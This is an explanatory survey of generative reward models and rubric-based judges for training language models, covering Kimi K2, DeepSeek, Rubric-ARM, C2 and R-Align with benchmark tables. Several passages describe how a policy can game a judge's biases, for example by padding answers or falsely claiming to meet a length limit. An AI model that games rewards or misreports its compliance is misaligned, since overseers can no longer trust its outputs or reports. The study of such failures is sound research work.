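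Recalibrating the critic on checkable tasks helps only with tricks that also appear in those tasks. A policy could learn to end every story with a wistful line about the sea, and training the critic on mathematics problems would not teach it that the habit is tiresome. The results of proofs and unit tests also contain no information about which of two condolence letters is kinder, so the critic's standard for judging kindness has to come from pre-training, the preference data used in fine-tuning, or the rubrics.

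Calibration on checkable tasks could even make the critic worse at judging open-ended ones. In mathematics, a clear sequence of steps and a definite conclusion often accompany a correct answer, so a critic trained on outcomes may learn to reward them. It could then give higher scores to short stories written that way, even though the style would make them worse.

The critic might also learn one way of judging for checkable tasks and another for everything else. RM-R1's smallest DeepSeek-based judge did much better in mathematics than on everyday requests, although its training data included both. With such a split, continued training on checkable tasks could leave the critic's judgment on open-ended tasks unchanged, or gradually erode what it had learned from preference data. The team adds a loss on hand-picked, high-quality examples to stop K2 from forgetting, but doesn't report whether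 any of those examples involve judging.

K2's results are consistent with the claim but don't establish it. On Arena-Hard v2.0, where a language model compares answers to difficult prompts, K2 had a win rate of 85.0% in creative writing, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next-best model in the comparison, and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's other hard prompts, K2 had 54.5%, below Claude Opus 4's 59.7%. K2's clearest lead was therefore in creative writing, one of the areas where the team used the self-critique reward.

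A policy trained to score well with a language-model judge may also score well with the one in the benchmark, whether or not people like its stories, so human votes are better evidence. On July 17, 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On the team's own Chinese benchmark of real user requests, K2 beat ChatGPT-4o in 65.4% of comparisons and lost in 17.0%.

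These results reflect the whole training run. The team pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, fine-tuned it on a large set of selected examples, limited the length of its answers during reinforcement learning, and began that training with more random sampling to get varied answers to creative prompts. Any of these could have improved its writing. The paper includes no ablation (a comparison run with one part of the method removed) for either the critic or its recalibration.

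A direct test would start two runs from the same checkpoint, freeze the critic in one and keep recalibrating it in the other. Blinded raters would then compare the two policies' writing. Researchers would also need to test both critics against human preferences on prompts with no checkable content. If recalibration improved the critic's accuracy in mathematics but not on those prompts, the main claim would fail even if K2 still wrote well. "Self-evaluating agents: rubrics trained against verified outcomes" covers more controlled evidence.

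*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a method that depends less on such a transfer. Before the judge is used in policy training, several frontier models score sample answers against the same rubric, and their median score on each criterion becomes the judge's target. If three models give an answer 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for tone, the target is 0.5. Training then rewards the judge for valid formatting and for matching the targets, but not for its written reasoning.

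A program can check whether the judge matched the median of the frontier models' scores, so subjective criteria become checkable in a narrow sense. The judge trains directly on the kind of criterion it will later apply, while K2's critic does not when it trains on mathematics problems. But the judge learns the frontier models' opinions. Using the median removes one model's unusual score but keeps any preference that most of the models share.

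### When the writer is also the judge

Using one model as both actor and critic gives the critic the same abilities as the actor and means it can improve as the actor improves. Moonshot also avoids building a separate judge that could fall behind. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to better policies, so a trillion-parameter judge should be harder to exploit than a small one.

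The obvious worry is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing by others. In a 2023 study of LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and they considered their data too limited to settle whether the bias was real.

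This form of self-preference matters less in K2's loop because the critic compares K2's answers only with each other. If it overrates them all equally, their ranking stays the same. The bias would matter more if the critic compared K2's answers with those of a person or another model.

The loop is risky because the critic may prefer whichever answer is most typical of K2. Suppose 20% of K2's answers end with an aphorism, and the critic picks the answer with the aphorism 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. If the reward is the share of comparisons won, an aphorism raises an answer's reward by 0.1 on average, however common aphorisms become. With $\tau$ at 1, an update that fully reaches its target multiplies the odds of an aphorism by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. After 20 such updates, 65% of the answers would end with one.

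The example simplifies real training, where updates stop short of their targets and other features of an answer also matter. But it shows how a mild preference can make an occasional habit standard. Moonshot can write a new prescriptive rubric once someone notices the habit, as it presumably did with opening compliments. Until then, the critic is unlikely to penalize the habit, because it has the same preferences as the actor.

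The two roles can also share factual errors. If K2 has wrongly learned that a treaty dates from 1848, most of its essays on the subject will give that date, and the critic may mark down an essay that gives the correct one. A question with a known answer would expose the mistake, but an essay prompt usually doesn't have one.

"Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence" does not specify whether the actor and critic share weights throughout training. If they do, training either one also changes the other. Keeping the critic as a separate copy would give the team more control over it, but the copy could fall behind the actor between updates.

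DeepSeek had used a similar arrangement before K2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company had DeepSeek-V3 give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, and used voting to make the feedback more reliable. With a majority vote over six judgments, V3's score on RewardBench rose from 87.0 to 89.6. Its scores improved on hard chat, safety and reasoning, and stayed at 96.9 on ordinary chat.

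Majority voting reduces a judge's random errors but amplifies its consistent biases. The critic that picks the answer with the aphorism 60% of the time would pick it 68% of the time if it followed the majority of five independent judgments. Adding a judge with different biases would be a better safeguard than taking more votes from the same one.

### Generative judges in later Kimi and DeepSeek models

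Moonshot expanded its use of generative judges in Kimi K2.5, a later model built on K2. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using them for coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artifacts, as well as for chat. The judges assess qualities such as level of detail, an artifact's appearance and how strictly the model followed its instructions. Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the policy can't specialize in satisfying just one.

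K2 used results on checkable tasks to improve the critic's judgment on other tasks, whereas in K2.5, generative judges add a more detailed assessment to verified rewards. For example, a program might check that a website works while the judge assesses how it looks. For tasks like this, the developer no longer has to assume that skill in mathematics carries over to design.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* does not explain how the two rewards combine. If an attractive but broken website can score higher than a plain, working one, the policy may neglect function for appearance. Moonshot presents the K2.5 judges as an extension of K2's critic but doesn't mention continuing to recalibrate them on checkable tasks. K2.5's benchmarks cover reasoning, code, vision and agent tasks but not creative writing, so they offer no further evidence on whether recalibration improved K2's judgment on subjective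 tasks.

Moonshot has since announced Kimi K3, a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the announcement (Kimi, 2026), the company left the details of K3's training to a separate technical report.

DeepSeek went furthest in combining the two roles. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself acts as the generative reward model and judges answers using rubrics. DeepSeek also applies reinforcement learning directly to the judging, so the model learns to write and assess answers at the same time.

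DeepSeek claims that this makes the scores highly robust and requires only a small but diverse set of human annotations. If those annotations cover open-ended answers, V4 trains directly on the kind of judgment that K2's critic was supposed to learn from checkable tasks. However, *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't describe the annotations, and its account of the method doesn't compare it with a scalar reward model or a separate judge. It also doesn't address whether training one model in both roles reinforces the model's existing habits.

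V4's final benchmark scores would be poor evidence on these questions anyway. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for different fields, then trained the released model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them on text the released model had written. The reward model's judgments therefore affect the released model only through the specialists.

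## Rubric-ARM: training the writer of the criteria and the judge in turns

Rubric-ARM trains a model specifically to write good criteria, rewarding it when a separate judge's verdict matches the preference label. Xu and colleagues built both models from Qwen-3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. The RM-R1 and K2 teams did not train a model specifically for writing criteria. RM-R1's training rewards a whole judgment at once, and Moonshot's staff wrote K2's rubrics by hand.

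### Rewarding a rubric for its verdict

The reinforcement learning stage has labels for the preferred answers but none for the rubrics. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the rubric as a "latent action", a hidden step that training can score only by its result. The goal is

$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)}\left[\mathbb{I}(o = o^*)\right]$$

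where $\pi_r$ is the writer, $\pi_j$ is the judge, $r$ is the rubric, $o$ is the verdict and $o^*$ is the label. The bracket equals 1 if verdict and label match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg straight from the fridge for a soft yolk. Answer A gives a time of six and a half minutes and little else. Answer B gives a range of six to ten minutes, explains how to cool the egg, and lists its vitamins. A rubric gives weight 2 to a precise, correct time and weight 1 to clear steps. A gets marks of 1 and 0.5, for a score of 0.83, and B gets 0.5 and 1, for 0.67. Now suppose the rubric also includes a criterion with weight 1 for covering nutrition, which seems natural for a question about food but isn't something the user asked about. A gets 0 for it and B gets 1, so A's score falls to 0.63 and B's rises to 0.75, which ranks the worse answer first.

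Rubric-ARM's judge compares the answers without adding up marks, but an irrelevant criterion can still sway it. In training, the writer produces six rubrics for each prompt. If two mention nutrition and the judge wrongly picks B under only those two, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of 0.71 for the four good rubrics and −1.41 for the other two, so the writer becomes less likely to include the nutrition criterion.

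The same criterion could earn the full reward on a different pair whose preferred answer happens to include such facts. RM-R1's training has the same weakness, which "R-Align: right verdicts for wrong reasons" covers.

The writer marks each criterion as a hard rule, taken from an explicit requirement, or as a principle, such as clarity. The judge first checks the most important hard rule that it can verify objectively, then goes through the rest. Xu and colleagues instruct the writer not to mention the topic of the request, but the trained writer mentioned it in both of their printed examples. In one, the prompt describes the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. The first hard rule required the answer to address thumb wars, so the judge rejected an answer about armed conflict. A rubric that followed the instructions might not have tested whether the answer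 was about thumb wars.

### The schedule and the variance argument

The rubric writer and the judge first learn to imitate synthetic rubrics and judgments. Reinforcement learning then alternates between them for three rounds, each on a new part of the data that Liu, Xu and colleagues released in *OpenRubrics*. In each round, the judge trains first, using one stored rubric per prompt. It earns one reward for a correct verdict and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. The judge then stays fixed while the writer trains, and each rubric's reward comes from a single verdict.

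Xu and colleagues argue that updating both models at once would be unstable because a rubric's reward depends on the judge, and the judge would keep changing. They support their schedule with a calculation of gradient variance. A gradient gives the direction of a training step, and since the program estimates it from samples, the estimates scatter. Their variance measures how much. For the judge with a fixed rubric $\bar r$, and for the writer, the variances are

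$$\text{Var}(g_j \mid \bar r) = p(\bar r)\,(1-p(\bar r))\,\|u_j\|^2$$

$$\text{Var}(g_r) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\|u_r\|^2\right] + \text{Var}_r\left(p(r)\,u_r\right)$$

Here $p(r)$ is the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric $r$, and $u_j$ and $u_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the judge's and the writer's outputs. The second term in the writer's variance arises because different rubrics give updates in different directions.

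Suppose the writer produces two rubrics equally often, and the judge is right 90% of the time with one and 50% with the other. Let $u_j$ and $u_r$ have length 1, with $u_r$ pointing in opposite directions for the two rubrics. The judge's variance then averages 0.17, while the writer's is 0.66 because the second term adds 0.49.

The theorem shows that the writer's updates are noisier than the judge's, provided that the writer's gradients aren't much smaller. This is a reason to train the judge first, so that the writer gets a reliable reward. But the theorem does not compare alternating updates with simultaneous ones, and neither do the paper's ablations. The formulas also leave out the step in which GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. In the example the mean is 0.7, and subtracting it removes the second term. The difference in noise may therefore be smaller in real training than the theorem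 suggests.

### Results on fixed pairs of answers

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on ten tests, 4.7 points above Rubric-RM from *OpenRubrics*. Rubric-RM also has a separate writer and judge, but both learned only by imitation. The table separates the results of five tests of explicit instructions, such as "use exactly two paragraphs", from those of five tests of other requests.

| Judge | Explicit instructions | Other requests | All ten |
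|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, prompted to write rubrics and judge | 53.8 | 64.0 | 58.9 |
| RM-R1 (7B, Qwen-based) | 51.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Rubric-RM (two 8B models) | 64.7 | 75.4 | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM (two 8B models) | 70.1 | 79.5 | 74.8 |
| RM-R1 (32B, DeepSeek-based) | 66.6 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | 82.3 | 78.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved both the rubric writer and the judge, but the imitation training before it had produced a larger gain, 11.2 points over the prompted model. Rubric-ARM does best on requests with requirements that a rubric can list. The larger RM-R1 still does better on other requests. Taking a majority vote over five judgments raised Rubric-ARM's average to 76.2.

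Training the writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4, and removing the format reward lowered it to 72.6. In both cases, most of the loss came from one test of precise instructions, where the score fell from 41.9 to about 25. Losses on the other nine tests averaged only 0.8 and 0.6 points, so the order of training seems to matter less than the overall averages suggest. Xu and colleagues didn't test a trained writer with an untrained judge, or the reverse, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

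Rubric-ARM is also less sensitive than other judges to which answer comes first. Swapping the order changed its scores by 1.3 points on average, compared with 4.6 and 6.2 for the two RM-R1 judges and 22.1 for RRM, all with 7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues shuffled the answers during the judge's training, which probably explains much of its lower sensitivity.

On a benchmark of writing preferences that none of the reward models had trained on, Rubric-ARM picked the preferred text about 63% of the time. Claude Opus 4 scored 61%, and two scalar Skywork models scored 53% and 47%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best of these judges predicts writing preferences rather poorly.

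### Policies trained with Rubric-ARM

Xu and colleagues used their judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both offline and online. The offline experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the policy learns from pairs of its own answers that a judge has already labeled. The online experiment used GRPO to train the policy on fresh answers. The judge compared each answer with the policy's reference answer twice, swapping their order the second time. An answer earned 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one, and 0 for losing both.

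The first columns below show offline results on IFEval, which checks explicit instructions by program, and the average of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where language models compare answers:

| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 77.3 | 41.0 |
| Skywork, scalar | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| ArmoRM, scalar | 76.0 | 43.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 48.6 |
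| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 51.7 |
| Rubric-ARM, repeated rounds | 80.8 | 53.4 |

Both scalar models made the policy slightly worse at following explicit instructions, while the rubric judges made it better. About 60% of Rubric-ARM's lead over Skywork in the last column comes from the version of Arena-Hard that corrects for style, where Rubric-ARM scored 59.5 and Skywork 50.3. The rubrics may have made the judge less sensitive to presentation. However, Xu and colleagues took the scalar results from earlier papers, and this Skywork model is older than the one that outscores RM-R1 on the newer benchmarks.

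The advantage nearly disappears in creative writing, where the policy scored 39.0 after one round with Rubric-ARM and 39.3 after several, compared with 38.8 for another rubric-based method.

The online comparison includes a policy trained with RM-R1 as the judge, which RM-R1's developers had left out. The policy's average score across IFEval, IFBench (a harder test of explicit instructions) and AlpacaEval rose from 46.8 to 52.3 with RM-R1 and to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM led on all three. Programs check the answers on IFEval and IFBench, so the gains there can't merely reflect another language-model judge's preferences. However, the online experiment didn't include a scalar reward model, so it compares only two kinds of generative judge.

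Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-ARROW*, have since extended alternating training to a pointwise judge.

### When untrained rubrics mislead the judge

Instead of training a writer, a developer could ask a model to write rubrics and then use them. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether this helps. They trained reasoning judges from two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu 3 and Qwen3, and gave them rubrics written by the same models before this training. They tested the judges on the hard comparisons from RM-Bench.

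Most rubrics hardly changed the judge's confidence in the correct answer. The researchers then had GPT-5 rate five rubrics for each pair and kept 300 pairs that had both a good and a bad one:

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 accuracy | Qwen3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Rated bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

Untrained rubrics made almost no difference on average, because the good ones and the bad ones cancelled out. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges do worse with self-generated rubrics than with human-written ones, and that extra computation at test time doesn't close the gap.

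C2's remedy starts by sorting rubrics according to their effect on an untrained judge. The judge's margin is the log-probability it gives the correct verdict minus the log-probability it gives the wrong one:

$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar l \mid c, r)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt with its two answers, $l$ is the correct verdict, $\bar l$ is the wrong one, and $m_\emptyset$ is the margin without a rubric. A rubric $r$ is helpful when $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading when $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$.

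In the egg example, suppose the judge gives the better answer a 70% chance without a rubric, for a margin of 0.85. A rubric about timing raises the chance to 90%, for a margin of 2.20, and counts as helpful. The rubric with the nutrition criterion lowers it to 40%, for a margin of −0.41, and counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 60% is neither, because it reduces the margin but leaves the verdict correct. For 93% of the 5,000 training pairs, Qwen3 wrote at least one helpful and one misleading rubric within 96 attempts, which shows how much its criteria vary from one sample to the next.

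Kawabata and Sugawara used the most helpful and the most misleading rubric to train both models. They trained the writer with DPO to prefer the helpful rubric, and the judge with GRPO to pick the better answer and label the rubric as helpful or misleading. When the trained judge labels a rubric as misleading, the system discards the rubric and runs the judge again without one.

C2 raised the average score on four benchmarks from 74.7 for the reasoning judge to 78.5 with Qwen3, and from 55.0 to 58.3 with Tulu 3. It was also much less sensitive to bad rubrics. When their share rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of the ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. C2 needs more than twice as much text per judgment, but it stayed about two points ahead when the ordinary judge used the same amount of computation for majority voting.

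In a blind check of 80 rubrics from each writer, training reduced the share with at least one irrelevant criterion from 26% to 13% and the share with only vague criteria from 34% to 5%. However, the share with criteria that went beyond the prompt's requirements rose from 13% to 19%. The trained writer sometimes invented requirements to separate two answers more sharply.

C2 also measures the contributions of the writer and the judge separately, which Xu and colleagues did not do. Replacing the trained writer with the untrained one lowered performance by 1.5 points with Qwen3 and 1.2 with Tulu 3. Replacing the judge trained to question rubrics with an ordinary one lowered it by 2.3 and 1.8 points. A trained writer therefore improves judging, but teaching the judge when to ignore the rubric helped somewhat more.

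This evidence doesn't transfer directly to Rubric-ARM, whose writer sees only the prompt and so can't say which answer is better. C2's writer sees both answers. Some of its rubrics contain the solution to a mathematics problem, and one states that the second answer is better. The margin test would favour such a rubric even if its criteria were useless, so part of C2's gain may come from solving the problem or comparing the answers a second time.

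A judge can also misapply good criteria. In an example from Xu and colleagues, Rubric-RM's rubric correctly required two paragraphs, but its judge counted three in an answer that had two and rejected it. In one of C2's examples, the rubric correctly identified an infinite loop, but the judge attributed the loop to the wrong answer.

C2's judge produced better policies than the ordinary reasoning judge. Kawabata and Sugawara trained policies by DPO on 20,000 pairs and measured their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. The Tulu 3 policy scored 25.0 with C2 and 19.0 with the ordinary judge, and the Qwen3 policy scored 40.9 and 38.2, respectively. They didn't include a scalar reward model either.

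A writer trained alongside one judge might also learn to suit only that judge. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) offers some reassurance about rubrics in general. The rubrics it refines on synthetic pairs of answers beat directly generated ones with five different judges on each of three benchmarks, with relative gains of 3% to 12%.

### Fixing the criteria before training starts

If rubric quality matters so much, a developer can have the strongest available model write a rubric once for each prompt and reuse it. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, before the policy writes any answers. GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric from the prompt alone, and a smaller model writes programs that check requirements such as length, required words and format.

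During training, a judge marks every criterion as met, partly met or not met, which gives the rubric score $s_r$. It also gives the whole answer an overall score $s_g$ without using the rubric. The share of programs that the answer passes is $s_c$. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

For prompts without checkable requirements, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1 + \alpha$. The weight $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. The researchers reason that the policy's answers become similar in overall quality during training, so detailed criteria then distinguish them better.

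With GPT-5's rubrics alone, the judge scored 77.0 on RewardBench 2, below the 80.0 it reached with no rubric. Combining the rubrics with the judge's overall score raised the result to 84.7, and adding the programs raised it to 85.1, one point above the newer Skywork model. Even a very strong writer's rubric can apparently omit something that the judge detects when it scores the answer as a whole.

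Weng and colleagues trained four policies on 13,000 prompts for instruction following, writing and decision support. The average score over five benchmarks rose for all four. The gains ranged from 4.7 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B (from 60.7 to 65.4) to 8.7 points for Qwen3-4B (from 51.4 to 60.1). The largest gain on a single benchmark was in creative writing, where Qwen3-4B rose from 59.4 to 79.8. But GPT-4.1 graded that benchmark, so the increase may partly reflect a style that language-model judges score highly.

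They also ran a direct comparison with a scalar reward model, keeping the prompts, settings and training budget the same. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen:

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), scalar | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
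| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The full system's advantage over the scalar model is almost entirely in following explicit instructions. On WritingBench, the scalar model beat the rubric alone and came within 0.6 points of the full system. The rubrics still helped there, since the overall score alone reached only 53.2. The comparison may also understate what a scalar model can do, because Skywork is built on Llama and the policy on Qwen. Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch can make a good reward model much less effective in training.

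As with K2's handwritten rubrics, people can inspect these rubrics before training begins, and could delete the nutrition criterion from the egg rubric at that point. Rubric-ARM's writer could also produce its rubrics in advance because it too needs only the prompt. In either case, the developer would still have to revise the rubrics if the policy later learned a new way to pad its answers.

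## R-Align: right verdicts for wrong reasons

When a judge writes new criteria for every prompt, nobody can inspect them in advance, and the usual training does little to make them good. RM-R1's reward, for example, depends on the verdict, not on the criteria or the critique. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges pick the better answer for bad reasons, then trained judges whose reasons also had to pass a check.

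### What a verdict-only reward leaves open

In an example from *R-Align*, a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible. Answer A sympathizes and gives a bulleted list of three things that might help. Answer B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. Suppose a judge in training writes four judgments of this pair. Two pick A for its sympathy, one picks A for its bullet points, and one picks B. The label is A, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of 0.58 for each judgment that picked A and −1.73 for the other. The update reinforces the reasoning about bullet points as strongly as the reasoning about sympathy. A policy trained with this judge could later earn reward by adding bullet points to unsympathetic answers.

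Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, put the same point as an equation. The expected verdict-only reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{I}(v = v^*)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(v^* \mid x, y_A, y_B)\right]$$

where $v$ is the verdict, $v^*$ is the label and $\pi$ is the judge. The right-hand side contains the probability of the correct verdict and nothing else. Two judges with equal probabilities earn equal rewards, even if one checks every fact and the other always writes that its choice is "more comprehensive".

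Guessing makes this worse because a guess between two answers is right half the time, while a wrong derivation seldom ends in the right number. Suppose a judge understands 50 of 100 pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets about 75 right, a third of them by luck. Training then reinforces whatever the judge wrote in those 25 cases.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models are right for the wrong reasons on two kinds of task. On mathematics problems, models hardly ever reached a correct answer through an invalid solution. On HelpSteer3, a data set in which people compare two answers and explain their preference, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from the smallest DeepSeek-based RM-R1 judge.

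### How common spurious correctness is

Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with a bad justification "spurious correctness". To detect it, they compare the judge's rationale with a reference judgment of the same pair, written by Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged several human annotators' comments into one explanation. Two other benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, supply only labels, so Gemini received the label and explained why the preferred answer was better.

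Gemini 3 Pro also did the checking. It picked out the decisive factors in the reference, looked for them in the judge's rationale, and then passed or failed the rationale. A vague remark such as "A is more detailed" fails if the reference points to a specific error. The rate of spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts whose rationale fails}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

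Lai and colleagues also report a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. A judge with 74.1% accuracy and 40% spurious correctness has a fidelity score of 44.5%.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 spurious | PPE accuracy | PPE spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 62.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 64.7 | 6.9 |
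| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 68.7 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, not thinking | 75.9 | 24.9 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| RM-R1, Qwen-based (32B) | 75.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 64.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-based (32B) | 73.2 | 50.7 | 64.9 | 46.5 |
| RRM (32B) | 74.7 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 62.4 |

Accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a judge's reasons are sound. Across the 14 existing judges in the study, the more accurate ones tended to have less spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 (the published scores give a correlation of about −0.76). But judges with nearly equal accuracy can have very different rates of spurious correctness. On PPE-Preference, RRM agreed with the labels more often than Gemini 3 Pro did, yet most of RRM's correct verdicts failed the check.

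Luck alone can't explain why 59% of RRM's correct verdicts were spurious. RRM was wrong on about 25% of the HelpSteer3 pairs. If every error was an unlucky guess, it would have made roughly as many lucky guesses, and only about 34% of its correct verdicts would be spurious. RRM probably relied on features such as length or layout that often accompany the better answer, although the check may also have rejected some sound reasons.

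Of the two RM-R1 judges, only the Qwen-based one had instructions to write criteria. It had much less spurious correctness than the DeepSeek-based judge on all three benchmarks, but its accuracy was only 1 to 3 points higher. In RM-R1's own ablation, the instruction added about half a point of accuracy, so writing criteria may improve a judge's reasons more than its verdicts. But the Qwen-based judge had also learned from traces by Claude and o3, which could explain the difference just as well.

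### Making the reasons count

R-Align adds the check to the judge's reinforcement learning. For every training pair, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference judgment in advance. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict, and a second model compares the rationale with the reference. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes, and 0 otherwise. In the presentation example, the four judgments would now earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the judgment about bullet points becomes less likely.

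Calling Gemini for every judgment would have cost too much, so GPT-OSS-120B did the checking during training. Its decisions matched Gemini's fairly well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 84 to 91 on the three benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B often showed spurious correctness when it acted as a judge, so finding a known reason in a text is evidently easier for it than working out the reason unaided.

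Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 this way, and two more with the same settings but a verdict-only reward:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 spurious | RewardBench 2 spurious | PPE spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| + verdict-only training | 72.9 | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| + R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
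| + verdict-only training | 75.5 | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| + R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Verdict-only training made the larger judge more accurate but its reasons clearly worse, and it had little effect on the smaller judge's reasons. R-Align improved the reasons at both sizes without lowering accuracy on HelpSteer3. Since Gemini wrote the training references and ran the final test, some of that improvement may come from imitating Gemini's style of argument.

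### Whether better reasons train better policies

Lai and colleagues first compared two judges, RRM and Qwen3-14B, neither trained with R-Align. The judges' accuracies are within a point of each other on all three benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy, which earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to another model's answer to the same prompt and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. Quality kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge. With RRM, which gave worse reasons for its verdicts, quality rose and then collapsed, as Gao and colleagues had found with scalar reward models.

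They then trained policies with the judges from the table above. Averaging their results separately for the tests that programs can grade (mathematics, science questions, code and explicit instructions) and for those that language models grade gives a mixed picture:

| Judge used to train the policy | Five tests graded by programs | Three tests graded by language models | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
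| None (original policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Verdict-only, 8B | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| R-Align, 8B | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Verdict-only, 14B | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| R-Align, 14B | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

R-Align beat verdict-only training by about 2 points overall at both sizes. All the gains over the original policy came on tests graded by another language model, and every policy got slightly worse on the other tests. That loss was smaller with R-Align than with verdict-only training. But with the 8-billion-parameter judges, the policy lost least when the judge had no special training, and R-Align's policy fell from 32.0 to 26.9 at following explicit instructions.

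*R-Align* also reports that fidelity scores correlate with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, while accuracy correlates with it at only 0.22 to 0.38. The analysis covers only seven policies, and the collapsed RRM run accounts for much of the contrast. Without that run, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, so fidelity still predicts quality better, but by much less. The experiment shows that an accurate judge with bad reasons can ruin a policy, but it is hard to tell from one collapse how often that happens.

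### Matching human reasons one by one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared a judge's reasons with those people had given. They had GPT-5 split annotators' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons into separate reasons, three to seven per comparison. The judge lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict. Another model matches the two lists one to one, so that a broad remark can't earn credit for several specific reasons, and scores each match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all comparisons.

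One prompt asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini correctly picked answer B. o3's explanation cited A's failure to meet the limit or include the product's name, matching three of the four human reasons. o3-mini's explanation credited B for its emojis and for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, matching none of the human reasons. A policy could exploit o3-mini's reliance on such statements by claiming to meet a limit when it hadn't. Moonshot's rubric on self-justification targets this behavior.

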